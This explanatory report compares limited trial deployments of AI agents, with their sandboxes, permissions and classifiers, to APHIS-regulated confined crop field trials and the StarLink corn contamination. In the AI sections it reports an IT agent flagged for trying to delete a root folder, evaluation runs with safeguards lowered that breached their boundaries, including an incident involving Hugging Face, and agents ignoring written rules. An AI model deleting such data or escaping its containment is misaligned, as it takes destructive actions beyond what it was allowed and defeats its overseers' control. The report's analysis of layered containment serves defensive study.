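# Restricted trial deployment of AI agents and the record of confined field trials of engineered crops

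## What a confined crop trial and a trial deployment of an AI agent are

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task, for example by running code, browsing or making purchases. Developers often introduce a new agent through a trial deployment, in which they limit its early real-world use to certain users, tasks or computer environments. They hope the limits will keep any problems small.

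Developers of engineered crops have worked with the same idea for decades. The US Department of Agriculture began to require permits for planting these crops outdoors in 1987, and by 1993 researchers had carried out about 400 field tests under these permits (Rose, McCammon and Lively, 2006, *Workshop on Confinement of Genetically Engineered Crops During Field Testing*). Some engineered crops have nonetheless mixed with ordinary ones without authorisation, which the US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2008) has linked to controversy and financial harm. Although crops and agents have little in common, trials of both have a boundary, the set of restrictions that separates the trial from everything outside it. Both also risk a breach, in which the thing on trial or its effects cross that boundary without permission.

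### Engineered crops in the open field

Genetically engineered crops are plants whose DNA scientists have altered directly in a laboratory, often to make them resist pests or tolerate weedkillers. GAO's *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) gives a shorter official definition, crops whose genetic makeup people have modified. Taken literally, that would cover nearly every crop on a farm, because selective breeding also modifies genetic makeup, and some 8,000 years of it have left modern corn looking little like its wild ancestors.

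An engineered plant passes through three stages on its way to market, according to *Test and Post-Release Monitoring of Genetically Modified Organisms (GMOs)*, a manual from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (Brandenberg, Sensi and colleagues, 2011). It is studied under containment in a laboratory or greenhouse, then grown in confined field trials, then released commercially. After release, monitoring continues, but few measures limit the plant's contact with its surroundings. The field trials have to come before approval because regulators base their decision on the data. They want to know how the crop performs in local conditions, whether its genes can move into other plants and how it affects the organisms around it. Trial harvests also supply material for feeding studies.

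Greenhouse results alone can mislead. For *Transgene × Environment Interactions in Genetically Modified Wheat* (2010), Zeller, Kalinina and colleagues grew four lines of wheat with an added gene against powdery mildew, a fungal disease, each beside a matching line without the gene. They varied soil nutrients and fungicide in the greenhouse, then ran a similar experiment in a field. The gene raised resistance to mildew in every setting, but three of the engineered lines also grew shorter and set less seed outdoors. *Infestation of Transgenic Powdery Mildew-Resistant Wheat by Naturally Occurring Insect Herbivores* (2011) notes that these side effects had not appeared in the greenhouse. *Pyramiding of transgenic immune receptors from primary and tertiary wheat gene pools* (2023) reports a similar pattern in newer wheat with the same gene, where two lines had yellowed leaves in the field but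 not in the greenhouse. *Europe's first and last field trial of gene-edited plants?* (2018), by scientists who ran a trial of gene-edited camelina, an oilseed, makes the general point that performance in a growth cabinet does not guarantee performance outside. These scientists have an interest in easier access to field trials, but the wheat results support their claim.

Containment relies on physical barriers, backed by laboratory procedure and sometimes by traits that stop the organism from surviving or reproducing outside. An open field has no such barriers, so confinement relies on isolation distances, timing, the plant's own biology and the conduct of the people who handle it, under the terms of a permit. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) defines release into the environment as use outside the physical confinement of a laboratory, contained greenhouse or similar structure, so a confined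 field trial counts as a release under US law.

Brandenberg and colleagues say a trial usually covers about one hectare or less. Its rules have to keep genes from spreading, plants from persisting after the trial, and plant material from entering food or animal feed. The hazards may still be unknown at this stage, and the rules cannot make the plant itself safer, so they reduce risk by limiting exposure.

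Gene flow is the movement of genes into other plant populations, by pollen or by seed. Wind carries a little pollen from a trial plot of corn to neighbouring corn, and the kernels that form from it carry the engineered gene. Most corn pollen falls within two metres of the field's edge, but Rose and colleagues cite studies that recorded gene flow 400 to 800 metres from the source. They caution that these studies are hard to compare because their methods differ.

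Commingling is the mixing of trial seed or grain with ordinary seed or grain during planting, harvest, storage or transport. For example, kernels caught inside a harvester at the trial plot can fall into the next farmer's load. Commingling does not require pollen to travel, so a wide gap between fields does not prevent it.

A volunteer is a plant that grows from seed left by an earlier planting. Kernels dropped during a trial harvest can sprout the following spring among the farmer's next crop, and the combine then harvests both together. A volunteer that flowers before harvest can also start gene flow a season after the researchers have left. Confinement therefore has to continue after the trial ends.

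*Biological and Operational Considerations for Bioconfinement* (2004), a report on engineered organisms by a US National Academies expert committee, concluded that no single method will achieve complete confinement in the real world. The committee advised developers to combine methods with different weaknesses, so that one failure does not lead to another, and to decide early how much escape they could accept. Ten escaped individuals a year might be harmless for one organism but too many for another. Escaped genes can also multiply, so the initial count may understate the problem.

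Confinement is also harder in larger or longer trials. One or two methods might be enough on a tenth of an acre or over a few hours, but the same plants on 100 acres or over many years could need several to reach the same level of confinement. A small trial without problems is therefore weak evidence that a large one would have none. Even the largest trials before commercial release, with up to 100 sites of up to 1,000 acres each, may cover a tiny area compared with what farmers later plant.

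### AI agents and the boundaries around them

Experts have not agreed on a definition of an AI agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for organisations from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes most agents as able to plan, make decisions and act over several steps towards a goal that a user has set.

An agent works in a loop. Its model, usually a large language model, receives the goal and standing instructions and produces a next step. It then calls a tool, a piece of software that can write to a file, update a database or make a payment. The result returns to the model as input, and the loop repeats until the task is finished or something stops it.

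Tools set an agent apart from a chatbot. In a conversation, a model's mistake often stays on the screen as text, but *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that in live software the same mistake can delete a file, leak a secret or make an unintended transfer. In *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026), a developer interviewed at IBM described an IT agent that the company's security team had flagged for "trying to find and delete root folder", the top-level directory that holds everything else on a machine.

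How much damage an agent can do depends heavily on its permissions. An agent that can read a customer database but not write to it might leak a record but cannot erase one. IMDA separates this range of possible actions from autonomy, the degree to which the agent decides how to proceed. Autonomy ranges from a person approving every action to the agent working alone, with people auditing the results later.

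Developers put three kinds of boundary around an agent, and most trials use more than one.

The first limits the environment. A sandbox is an isolated computer environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems. If an office worker asks an agent to chart last year's sales, the agent might write a short program and run it in a sandbox. A bug in the program could spoil the chart but should not affect the company's files. Network limits restrict which outside addresses the agent can reach. The pharmaceutical company MSD requires agents built into other firms' software to stay, by default, within the product they came with.

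A developer can also limit who uses an agent by offering it first to selected customers or to its own staff. GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital public services, gave AI coding assistants to its own employees before any other part of government. It could train a small group of developers within one organisation and would hear about their problems sooner than from the whole civil service.

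The remaining kind of boundary limits the domain, meaning the tasks an agent may perform and the tools it may use. Bank of Singapore, a private bank, uses agents to draft memos on where a client's wealth came from. The agents extract figures, write and check, but they have no authority to accept a client, and a person must approve the memo. Dayos, an automation company, limits what an agent may do in its own IT helpdesk. The agent resolves about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30 per cent, it proposes a repair and waits for an engineer's approval. It does not handle the last 10 per cent, which include security changes, because mistakes there are severe and hard to undo.

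GovTech's first phase, which began in October 2025, combined all three. Only employees could use the assistants, only on systems that were not critical infrastructure, and only with built-in abilities, without connections to outside tool servers. In the second phase, which was beginning in May 2026, the agency planned to admit developers from other government bodies and, later, contractors. By then it had also let users choose sandboxes in which an agent runs some commands without asking permission each time. Each step made the assistants more useful and gave them access to more.

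Boundaries also differ in what enforces them. A developer can instruct a model not to use a certain tool, or configure the system so that the model cannot call it. IMDA recommends configuring the system wherever possible, because a model may fail to follow an instruction. A developer in the study by Lee and colleagues similarly complained that written rules for agents "are not really constraints", since an agent can violate them.

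*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes nested limits on an agent: first a sandbox, then restrictions on files and the network, then caps on how often the agent may call outside services and how much it may spend. Crop developers received similar advice about combining methods. Huang and Zhou acknowledge that tighter containment leaves the agent able to do less. Among the 35 IBM developers, too, common ways of controlling risk included reducing the autonomy and complexity that made the product worth building.

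It is harder to establish whether such limits work. MSD, GovTech, Bank of Singapore and Dayos described their own arrangements, but none reported how many harms its limits had stopped. The IBM developers said they lacked reliable ways to assess their controls. This difficulty is one reason to study breaches, because people have had to work out afterwards which limit failed.

### Trial deployments and evaluation runs

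Breaches of AI boundaries happen in two quite different activities, trial deployments and evaluation runs. In a trial deployment, an agent does real work for real users. An evaluation run is one attempt by an agent at a test task, made to measure what the model can do. For example, an evaluator might tell an agent to break into a simulated company network and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

In *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, OpenAI (2026) explained that, to measure a model's underlying capability, some tests lower safeguards that a customer would encounter, and that the results do not show how its public products ordinarily behave. One such safeguard is a classifier, a separate program that screens a model's activity for signs of misuse such as a cyberattack.

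Evaluation runs matter here too, because evaluators depend on boundaries just as developers do. Several of those boundaries failed in 2026, and the systems beyond them were real even though the runs were tests. OpenAI (2026) announced in July that a model evaluation had led to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and two outside testing organisations found further breaches soon afterwards.

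Running an agent with safeguards switched off tests a boundary more harshly than running it with them on. A deployed agent may sit behind a classifier, a set of permissions and a sandbox, and a dangerous action has to get past all of them. With the classifier off, only the remaining barriers can stop such an action, and the agent's assigned task is often to find weaknesses in computer systems. The National Academies recommended that crop developers test confinement methods separately as well as in combination, and a run of this kind comes close to a separate test. It provides strong evidence for the sandbox if the sandbox holds. A failure reveals a real weakness but gives no estimate of how often an ordinary customer's agent would exploit it.

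Trial deployments expose an agent to conditions that evaluation runs leave out. Real users make requests that no test designer thought of, and they leave the agent running for weeks among other software that keeps changing. IMDA warns that some failures, especially those that arise between several agents working together, may appear only over time and under realistic conditions. The mildew-resistant wheat also had problems that appeared only in the field. Trials are held for their realistic conditions, but those conditions also make it possible for the agent or crop to affect other people's property.

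### Five questions for each case

A corn plot in Iowa and a coding agent in a data centre fail in different ways. The same five questions nevertheless apply to both:

1. What was the boundary? The answer includes what people intended as well as what they built, because a limit that exists only in a permit or an instruction can fail without anything breaking.
2. How did it fail or hold? Pollen may cross a gap that everyone respected, or a worker may skip the cleaning of a machine. The remedy for one does little for the other.
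3. Who noticed, and after how long? The time between a breach and its discovery is the detection lag. The National Academies warned that even thorough monitoring will miss some escapes, so a trial with no reported breach may simply be one in which nobody found it.
4. What harm followed? Injury, environmental damage, lost data and lost sales are separate things, and a breach can cost a great deal of money without making anyone ill.
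5. What changed afterwards? A developer may repair one fault, or a regulator may rewrite the rules for everyone. Even a late discovery can reveal where the escaped material came from and who was responsible for it.

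## How a confined field trial is run

Before planting a US crop trial, the developer accepts written conditions for confining it. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), an agency of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), sets these conditions under part 340 of title 7 of the Code of Federal Regulations (7 CFR part 340). Some apply to the field, such as how far a corn trial must be from other corn. Others cover trucks and storerooms, or require monthly site visits for a year after harvest.

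### The law and its recent changes

APHIS first issued part 340 in 1987 under its powers to control plant pests, which include insects, fungi, bacteria and viruses that damage plants. The rules therefore cover an engineered plant only if it has a link to a plant pest, or if APHIS has reason to believe the plant is itself a pest. The link is often technical. APHIS's *Movement of Certain Genetically Engineered Organisms* (2025) lists Agrobacterium, a soil bacterium that scientists commonly use to carry new genes into plants, as a plant pest. An engineered plant with no such link needs no permission under part 340, even to be grown in an open field.

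In May 2020 APHIS replaced these rules with SECURE. According to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026), SECURE exempted some plants that conventional breeding could also have produced, and ended the requirement to review every new engineered plant separately. The National Family Farm Coalition and other groups sued in 2021. On 2 December 2024 a federal court in California ruled that APHIS had broken the law on how agencies make rules, and it vacated, or cancelled, all of SECURE. The earlier rules regained legal force that day, although APHIS did not restore their text to the Code of Federal Regulations until 16 June 2025. Permits APHIS had issued under SECURE stayed valid.

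USDA was preparing further changes in 2026. In May, its *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026) invited comment on whether engineered organisms should have separate rules, or whether part 330, which covers plant pests in general, could replace part 340. On 8 June, the White House office that reviews regulations received a narrower measure, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB* (2026). The measure was an interim final rule, which can take effect before the public has commented. Its planned exemptions included plants that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) already regulates and products that USDA has already reviewed and deregulated.

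Slides from APHIS's February 2026 *BRS Stakeholder Meeting* also outlined longer-lasting permits for moving organisms and looser shipping requirements. Most of these plans concern transport and duplicate reviews, but the EPA exemption could remove some field trials from APHIS's oversight. Bergeson (2026) reported in *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn* that APHIS had announced a new petition on 9 November. A petition asks the agency to stop regulating a particular engineered plant. If it succeeds, the restored rules let farmers grow the plant without a permit or notification.

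### Permits, notifications and the six performance standards

A developer who wants to plant a regulated crop outdoors needs either a permit or a notification. For a permit, APHIS reviews the particular trial and sets conditions to fit it. The agency introduced notification in 1993 as a quicker route for crops it already knew well. The developer certifies that the trial will meet six general standards and submits a plan for meeting them, but cannot plant until APHIS sends a letter of acknowledgement. The agency has 30 days to answer a notification for a field trial and generally takes up to 120 days to decide on a permit.

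APHIS does not accept notifications for noxious weeds, for plants that make drugs or industrial chemicals, or for plants likely to poison other organisms that feed on them. APHIS's *Notification User Guide with Reference To 7 CFR Part 340* (2025) also rules out wheat, sorghum and camelina, which need specific permit conditions to stay confined, and any crop that could pollinate weedy relatives near the site. SECURE had ended notifications, but the agency began accepting them again in February 2025. According to APHIS figures, it acknowledged 43 notifications and issued 879 permits in the 2025 fiscal year. Both totals include authorisations for shipping alone.

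The six performance standards require the developer to do the following:

1. Ship plant material so that living seed or tissue is unlikely to escape on the way, and keep it contained on arrival.
2. Plant the crop so that it does not accidentally mix with plants outside the trial.
3. Keep track of what all the material is while it is in use, then contain it or make it unable to grow.
4. Remove any living organism, such as Agrobacterium, that carried the new genes into the plant.
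5. Run the trial so that neither the crop nor its offspring can persist in the environment.
6. Leave nothing behind that is likely to sprout in later seasons, or control whatever does sprout so that it cannot persist.

These standards specify results, and the developer chooses the methods. A soybean breeder and a canola breeder can therefore meet them in different ways, but an inspector has less to measure than under a permit that sets a distance in feet.

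According to APHIS, whether a crop qualifies for notification most often depends on the fifth standard. In that standard, persistence means only a feral or lasting population that survives without human help. Corn rarely survives untended, so if trial pollen reached a neighbour's corn, the engineered gene might never establish itself in the wild. The neighbour's harvest could still carry the unapproved gene into the food supply. In its guidance, the agency addresses part of this gap by telling developers to stop pollen from reaching ordinary crops as well as wild relatives.

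### One trial from application to final report

An imaginary seed company wants to plant two acres of drought-tolerant corn on 1 May and chooses to apply for a permit. The steps and deadlines below come from APHIS's *Permit User Guide* (2025), which includes sample conditions for corn and soybean. A developer must obey any condition that APHIS writes into a permit, though the guide itself is not law.

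The company has to apply by 1 January, 120 days before planting. It describes the inserted DNA and the trait, and gives the acreage and four to six pairs of map coordinates marking out the site. It also describes the land's past use and says whether plants that could cross with the corn grow nearby. A written procedure must explain how staff will confine the crop. One named person takes responsibility for the whole trial, including mistakes by contractors. APHIS discourages choosing graduate students or other temporary staff for this role, probably because they could leave before the later deadlines.

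APHIS then drafts the conditions and sends them, with the company's trade secrets removed, to state officials for comment. In the 2025 fiscal year, release permits took 45 days on average, well within the limit.

The company plants its two acres on 1 May. It keeps a strip at least 10 feet (3 metres) wide around them, either bare or sown with a crop that looks different from corn and cannot cross with it. The strip makes stray plants easy to spot and gives machinery room to turn. The company must also either keep other corn out of a wider zone beyond the strip or control the trial plants' pollen in another way.

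The developer must send APHIS a planting report by 31 May. It gives the area, the engineered lines and the coordinates to five decimal places, which is precise to about a metre. Developers often seek permission for more sites than they use, so without this report an inspector might not know which field to visit. The developer must also report any approved site that it leaves unplanted.

Through the summer, staff walk the surrounding zone and pull up any stray corn before it flowers. They record each visit, and inspectors may examine the field and the records. If anyone suspects an escape, the company must call APHIS immediately and report it in writing within 24 hours. It has five working days to report less urgent findings, such as unexpected traits in the plants or unusual deaths among other organisms.

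After the harvest, workers clean the combine at the site, or remove any seed that could fall off on the road and finish cleaning elsewhere. No living trial seed may remain in a machine when it is next used on an ordinary crop. The company can keep some seed in contained storage, but it must make the rest unable to grow, for example by burning, steaming or grinding it. Stored seed remains regulated after the permit expires, so the company is still legally responsible for it years later.

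Because the corn set seed, staff must then look for volunteers at least every 30 days for at least a year. They check the plot, its margins, and the places where workers cleaned or loaded machinery. During this time, the company may sow only cover crops or erosion-control plants that look different from corn and cannot cross with it. Staff destroy every volunteer before it flowers. If the last two checks find any volunteers or together cover less than 60 days, monitoring continues. If the company had destroyed the corn before it set seed, a month of checks that found no volunteers could have been enough.

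The company must still file two reports. The field test report describes what happened to the crop and any harm to other plants, animals or the environment. It is due 180 days after the permit expires, which is late October of the second year for a permit running from 1 May. The final report on volunteers is due within three months of the last check, in about January of the third year. By then, the company has spent two years applying for, growing, monitoring and documenting one summer of corn. Most of the evidence that the crop stayed confined comes from the company, since inspectors visit a site on only a few days, if at all.

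### Crops that make drugs or industrial chemicals

Some engineered plants produce compounds for medicines or for industrial processes such as making detergent and paper. Traces of these plants in food could expose people to substances they were not meant to eat. Developers always need a permit for these plants, and APHIS has required stricter conditions since 2003.

The developer must keep a fallow zone at least 50 feet (15 metres) wide around such a trial, in which nothing grows for food or animal feed. Ordinary trial corn needs only 10 feet. The wider zone is meant to keep trial plants from mixing with a food crop during farm work. It does little to stop pollen, which can travel much farther.

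Machinery can carry seed across any gap, so the developer also reserves planters and harvesters for the trial from planting until the end of harvest. Before a machine returns to general use, the developer gives APHIS at least 21 days' notice of the cleaning, and an inspector checks the result. The same procedure applies to storage buildings, which are also labeled as not for food or feed. APHIS does, however, let the developer use a harvester on other crops earlier in the season if it cuts the drug crop last and then passes inspection.

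Everyone who handles the crop, including truck drivers, must complete an APHIS-approved training programme or work directly under someone who has completed one. The training covers each person's duties, who may enter the site and what to do after a spill. The developer keeps a record of what each person learned and when.

The restrictions continue into at least one later growing season. The developer needs permission to plant a food or feed crop on the site or in the fallow zone, and APHIS refuses if volunteer plants could reasonably end up in the harvest. Its policy is to inspect every site, with at least four visits for newcomers and three for organisations with two years of clean trials. Apart from the wider zone, most of the extra effort goes into people, machines and buildings.

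### How the measures against pollen work

An isolation distance works because pollen thins out as it travels, and a distant flower usually receives far more pollen from its own neighbours. APHIS takes its usual minimum from the standards of the Association of Official Seed Certifying Agencies, which seed growers use to keep plant varieties pure. Those growers can tolerate a few unwanted crosses, but a few crosses involving an unapproved gene may already count as a breach. The US distance for corn is 660 feet (about 200 metres), but some of the studies that Rose and colleagues reviewed recorded gene flow at two to four times that distance.

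Border rows are ordinary plants of the same crop that surround the trial and flower with it. In cotton, insects leaving the plot deposit much of their pollen on these rows before they reach another field, but the rows would not catch this pollen if they flowered a week late. APHIS's *Minimum Separation Distances to be used for Confined Field Tests* accepts 40 feet of border rows and a 10-foot gap instead of 660 feet between a trial and cotton not grown for seed. The rows can form engineered seed, so the sample permit for corn and soybean requires the developer to treat them as part of the trial.

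Corn sheds pollen from the tassel at the top of the plant, while its kernels form lower down on the ear. Workers can keep the pollen from spreading by bagging the tassels or cutting them off, which reduces the required distance from 660 feet to 10. The work is laborious, and they must bag or cut every tassel before it sheds. The company has to record the dates when workers place and replace the bags.

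Male-sterile plants make no working pollen, so they cannot fertilise a neighbour's crop, and nobody has to visit each plant at the right moment to prevent it. But they can still receive pollen and set seed, which may carry the engineered gene and can spill from a truck. Male sterility therefore protects only against escape through pollen, and only if the trait stays stable in the field.

With staggered flowering, the developer plants earlier or later than the neighbours so that the trial corn sheds pollen when no other corn within 660 feet is ready to receive it. Corn is ready when its silks, the threads on the ear that catch pollen, have emerged. A cool spring or a neighbour's late replanting can make the two periods overlap. A planting calendar alone would therefore not satisfy the permit, and staff have to check both fields as they grow.

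### Isolation distances for different crops

The US minimum separation distance for an open-pollinated trial ranges from 10 feet to 3 miles. These distances and the figures below come from an APHIS table last dated August 2013. The agency treats them as a starting point and can require longer ones.

| Trial crop | Minimum distance | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Soybean | 10 feet (3 m) | The plants mostly fertilise themselves, so the gap is there to prevent mixing by machinery |
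| Wheat | 100 feet (30 m), or 660 feet (200 m) from hybrid wheat production | The plants mostly fertilise themselves, but hybrid seed production depends on incoming pollen |
| Corn | 660 feet (200 m), or 10 feet with tassels bagged or removed | Wind carries the pollen |
| Canola | 660 feet (200 m) from other canola, or 1,320 feet (400 m) from field mustard | Field mustard depends more on pollen from other plants |
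| Alfalfa grown for seed | 1 mile (1.6 km) from other seed crops with leafcutter or alkali bees, or 3 miles (4.8 km) with honey bees | Bees carry the pollen, and honey bees range farther |

Much of the variation in isolation distance comes from how a plant reproduces, but the neighbouring crop and its purpose matter too. Hybrid seed producers use male-sterile plants as mothers. These plants have no pollen of their own to compete with stray pollen, so trial wheat must be kept more than six times as far from them as from an ordinary wheat field. Alfalfa grown as animal forage needs only 10 feet from another forage crop if fewer than 20 per cent of the trial plants are in flower. The distance is much greater next to a seed crop, because farmers would plant any contaminated seed in new fields the following year.

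Post-harvest restrictions depend instead on how long seed survives in the ground. The sample US conditions require a year of monitoring for both corn and soybean, although one crop's isolation distance is 66 times the other's. The minimum falls to six months in Hawaii and the US territories, where growing seasons are longer. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency varies the post-harvest period by crop, restricting land for longer after canola, whose seed can lie dormant in soil for years, than after corn.

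### Why confinement leaks at scale

Pollen can travel beyond an isolation distance, as it did from engineered bentgrass in Oregon, and seed can leave a site in machinery. The chance of a leak may be low for one small trial, but the chance of at least one leak rises with the number of trials.

Let p be the probability that a single trial leaks, and assume that trials are independent, so that a leak in one does not change the odds in another. A trial stays confined with probability 1 − p. All of n trials stay confined with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is:

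1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each trial independently has a 1 per cent chance of a problem, the chance of at least one problem in 100 trials is 63 per cent. A regulator who oversees all 100 should therefore expect some trouble, even though a developer running only one can reasonably expect none.

Real programmes are larger than that. In the 2025 fiscal year, developers planted trials at 848 US locations, according to APHIS. If each location had a 1 per cent chance of a leak, at least one leak would be almost certain, and the average would be between eight and nine. If the chance were one in a thousand, the probability of at least one leak would still be 57 per cent. To keep it below 5 per cent, each location would need a risk of less than about 1 in 16,500. These probabilities are illustrative, but they show how reliable a measure has to be to protect a national programme.

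The assumption of independence is also too simple, because one company may run dozens of trials with the same crew, machines and written procedures. A shared fault makes leaks occur together, so years with no leaks and years with many are both more likely than the formula implies.

What happens after a leak depends on the gene. *Population Genetics of Transgene Containment* (Haygood, Ives and Andow, 2004) modelled repeated leaks of engineered genes into wild plants and concluded that even a low rate of leakage can let a gene establish itself if it helps the plants survive or reproduce. By a standard approximation in population genetics, a single copy of a gene that raises reproduction by a small fraction s has a chance of roughly 2s of spreading in a large population instead of dying out. With an advantage of 5 per cent, one arrival succeeds about one time in ten, and after 20 arrivals the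 chance that at least one has succeeded is 88 per cent. A gene that brings no advantage in the wild, such as one that makes the plant produce a drug, is much less likely to spread this way, though it can still contaminate a harvest.

*Can Crop Transgenes Be Kept on a Leash?* (Marvier and Van Acker, 2005) went further, concluding that engineered genes were virtually certain to move beyond their intended destinations and that people probably could not retrieve them afterwards. The formula supports the first conclusion for crops that many people grow over many years, but it gives less reason for alarm about a single two-acre plot whose owner destroys it before flowering, because p may be very small.

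In 2004 the National Academies advised combining methods with different weaknesses, which lowers p, the chance that confinement fails in any one trial. Suppose distance alone would let pollen through in 1 trial in 100, and so would bagging alone. If the failures are independent, both occur in only 1 trial in 10,000, and the chance of a pollen leak somewhere in 100 trials drops from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent.

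That gain disappears quickly if one event can defeat both measures. A storm might tear off the bags and carry pollen farther than usual. If such storms strike 1 trial in 1,000, the chance of a leak in 100 trials returns to about 10 per cent, however well each measure works in normal weather. Careless staff can also defeat both measures, because a crew that misses tassels may also miss stray corn in the isolation zone.

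Adding measures against pollen also does not stop seed from escaping. Bags, border rows and a wide isolation zone might limit pollen escape to one trial in 10,000, but if workers leave kernels in the combine in one trial in 100, about one trial in 100 will still leak. Cleaning the combine more thoroughly would then reduce the risk more than further measures against pollen.

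## StarLink corn, 2000: a crop approved for animal feed only

StarLink was an engineered corn that US farmers grew commercially from 1998 to 2000. It was past the field-trial stage, so farmers could plant it without a USDA permit. EPA allowed the grain in animal feed and industrial products such as ethanol, but not in human food. In September 2000 an environmental group found traces of it in taco shells. The case is a test of whether a developer can limit a product to certain uses once it is on sale, as some makers of AI agents have since tried to do.

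### An unanswered question about allergies

StarLink plants make Cry9C, a protein that kills European corn borers and several other insects. The gene for it comes from *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), a soil bacterium that farmers have sprayed on crops as an insecticide for decades. US law treats such a protein as a pesticide, so the developer needed an EPA licence, called a registration, to sell the seed.

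EPA had already approved other Bt crops for food. The proteins in those crops had no features in common with known food allergens, and people had eaten them before because they also occurred in Bt sprays. Cry9C withstood heat and stomach acid in the company's own studies, as many food allergens do, and an animal study suggested that it might cause allergies. But its amino acid sequence did not resemble that of any known allergen. EPA's *White Paper Concerning Dietary Exposure to Cry9C Protein Produced by StarLink Corn* (2008) explains that no definitive test exists for whether a protein is an allergen when its source has no history of causing food allergy.

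The developer, which later became part of the French company Aventis CropScience, applied for approval for all uses in 1997, then narrowed its request to feed. EPA agreed in 1998 because it had found no other health risk, including from eating animals raised on StarLink. *Starlink Corn* (Bucchini and Goldman, 2002) reports that this was the first Bt crop registered only for feed. This kind of decision became known as a split approval. Aventis kept seeking approval for food use, but in February 2000 EPA's scientific advisers found no evidence that Cry9C was a potential food allergen and no evidence that it was not.

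### The rules for keeping StarLink apart

In a letter to AgrEvo, as the developer was then called, EPA (1999) allowed farmers to grow StarLink only for feed, industrial use or seed. Other corn could grow within 660 feet, the usual isolation distance for a corn trial, but its owner could sell it only for the same uses, even if the owner was a neighbour who had never bought StarLink.

Growers also had to plant some ordinary corn nearby as a refuge, where insects could survive without exposure to Cry9C. This slows the spread of resistance among the insects. A StarLink farm therefore normally produced two kinds of corn, and the harvested grain looked the same.

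The company had to carry out a plan for directing the grain to permitted uses and supply written instructions with the seed. It was liable if its customers broke the terms. The letter did not require anyone to test grain where farmers sold it, so keeping the corn out of human food depended on each person passing the instructions on to the next.

### From the cornfield to the taco shell

Farmers planted 9,018 acres of StarLink in 1998, 247,694 in 1999 and 350,420 in 2000, according to EPA's *Draft White Paper Concerning Dietary Exposure to Cry9C Protein* (2007). *StarLink*, by Lin, Price and Allen, puts the 2000 figure at about 362,000 acres, 40 per cent of it in Iowa. StarLink never exceeded 1.5 per cent of the corn in any state.

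Pollen then carried the gene into some of the corn next to StarLink fields. Under the 660-foot rule this corn should also have gone to feed or industry, but some of it entered the general market, along with some StarLink itself. Some growers told reporters that no one had warned them to keep the crop separate. Carter and Smith (2004), in *The Market Effect of a Food Scare*, also describe an investigation by Iowa's attorney general into letters from Aventis that asked growers to sign agreements about the crop. The company reportedly mailed the letters after the contamination became public but dated them April 2000.

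Most of the mixing happened after harvest. Farmers deliver corn to grain elevators, which store the crops of many farms. Each load drops into a pit, and machinery distributes it among the bins. *Two Approaches to Measuring the Economic Impact of StarLink Corn* (Schmitz, Schmitz and Moss, 2004) reports that some elevators did not know they were receiving StarLink. One farmer's load could therefore end up in grain that the elevator sold to several buyers.

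Some of those buyers were dry mills, which grind corn into meal and flour and leave the protein in. Taco shells are made from dry-milled corn. Wet mills, which make corn syrup, starch and oil, remove nearly all the protein, so their products carried almost no Cry9C.

On 18 September 2000 the *Washington Post* reported traces of StarLink in taco shells that Kraft sold under the Taco Bell brand. The finding came from Friends of the Earth, an environmental group campaigning for tighter control of engineered food. StarLink was not approved for food, so any trace in a taco shell would show that the restriction had failed.

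In January 2000, Aventis had already sent EPA a survey of farmers showing that some StarLink had gone to buyers who should not have received it. The corn in the taco shells probably came from the 1999 harvest or earlier, since little of the 2000 crop was in by mid-September. That makes the detection lag roughly a year for the public and at least eight months shorter for Aventis and EPA.

### How less than half a per cent of the crop spread so widely

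Later tests found StarLink in a far larger share of grain shipments than its acreage would suggest.

| Measure | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US corn acreage planted with StarLink | 1999 | 0.32% |
| US corn acreage planted with StarLink | 2000 | 0.43% |
| Feed corn shipments to Japan testing positive | April–September 2000 | 67% |
| Feed corn shipments to Japan testing positive | October 2000–March 2001 | 47% |
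| Feed corn shipments to Japan testing positive | April–September 2001 | 15% |
| Tests at US mills and elevators that were positive | April and August 2001 | About 9.5% |
| Tests at US mills and elevators that were positive | October 2005–September 2006 | About 0.01% |

The acreage and US test figures come from EPA and its final paper, and the Japanese test figures come from Carter and Smith. The US and Japanese tests are not directly comparable because an export cargo combines grain from many farms, so it is more likely to contain some StarLink.

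The gap between acreage and test results comes from grain mixing and the sensitivity of the tests. The standard test strip could detect one StarLink kernel among 800. The chance of finding at least one StarLink kernel rises with the number of kernels sampled, by the same formula as the chance of at least one leak among many trials.

Testers of grain bound for Japan took three samples of 800 kernels each, which gave them a 99 per cent chance of detecting StarLink if it made up one kernel in 500. A single truckload of StarLink, mixed evenly into 499 truckloads of ordinary corn, could therefore make all 500 fail. A shipment that tested positive might still be more than 99 per cent ordinary corn.

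The tests could also miss StarLink. If one kernel in 1,000 were StarLink, about 9 per cent of shipments would still pass, although a large cargo could contain millions of StarLink kernels, so a buyer with zero tolerance could not be certain of getting StarLink-free corn from the United States.

### The recall and the health investigation

EPA had set no permitted level of Cry9C in food, so any amount made a product illegal to sell, whether or not it was harmful. Companies recalled nearly 300 products. *The StarLink Situation* reports that in October 2000 three supermarket chains withdrew their own-brand taco shells, the food company ConAgra halted a mill in Kansas, and the grain traders Archer Daniels Midland and Cargill began testing corn as farmers delivered it.

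Aventis stopped selling the seed on 26 September and soon began buying back the grain at 25 cents a bushel above the market price to redirect it to permitted uses. On 12 October it asked EPA to cancel the registration.

After the news broke, consumers began reporting illnesses to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asked the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to investigate. CDC's *Investigation of Human Health Effects* (2001) covered 51 people who became ill after eating corn products. Of these, 28 had symptoms and timing consistent with an allergic reaction, and 17 of the 28 gave blood. An FDA laboratory tested their samples for antibodies to Cry9C of the type that causes immediate allergic reactions, called IgE. It ran the same test on 21 samples taken before StarLink existed and on six from people with multiple allergies. None of the human samples reacted to Cry9C.

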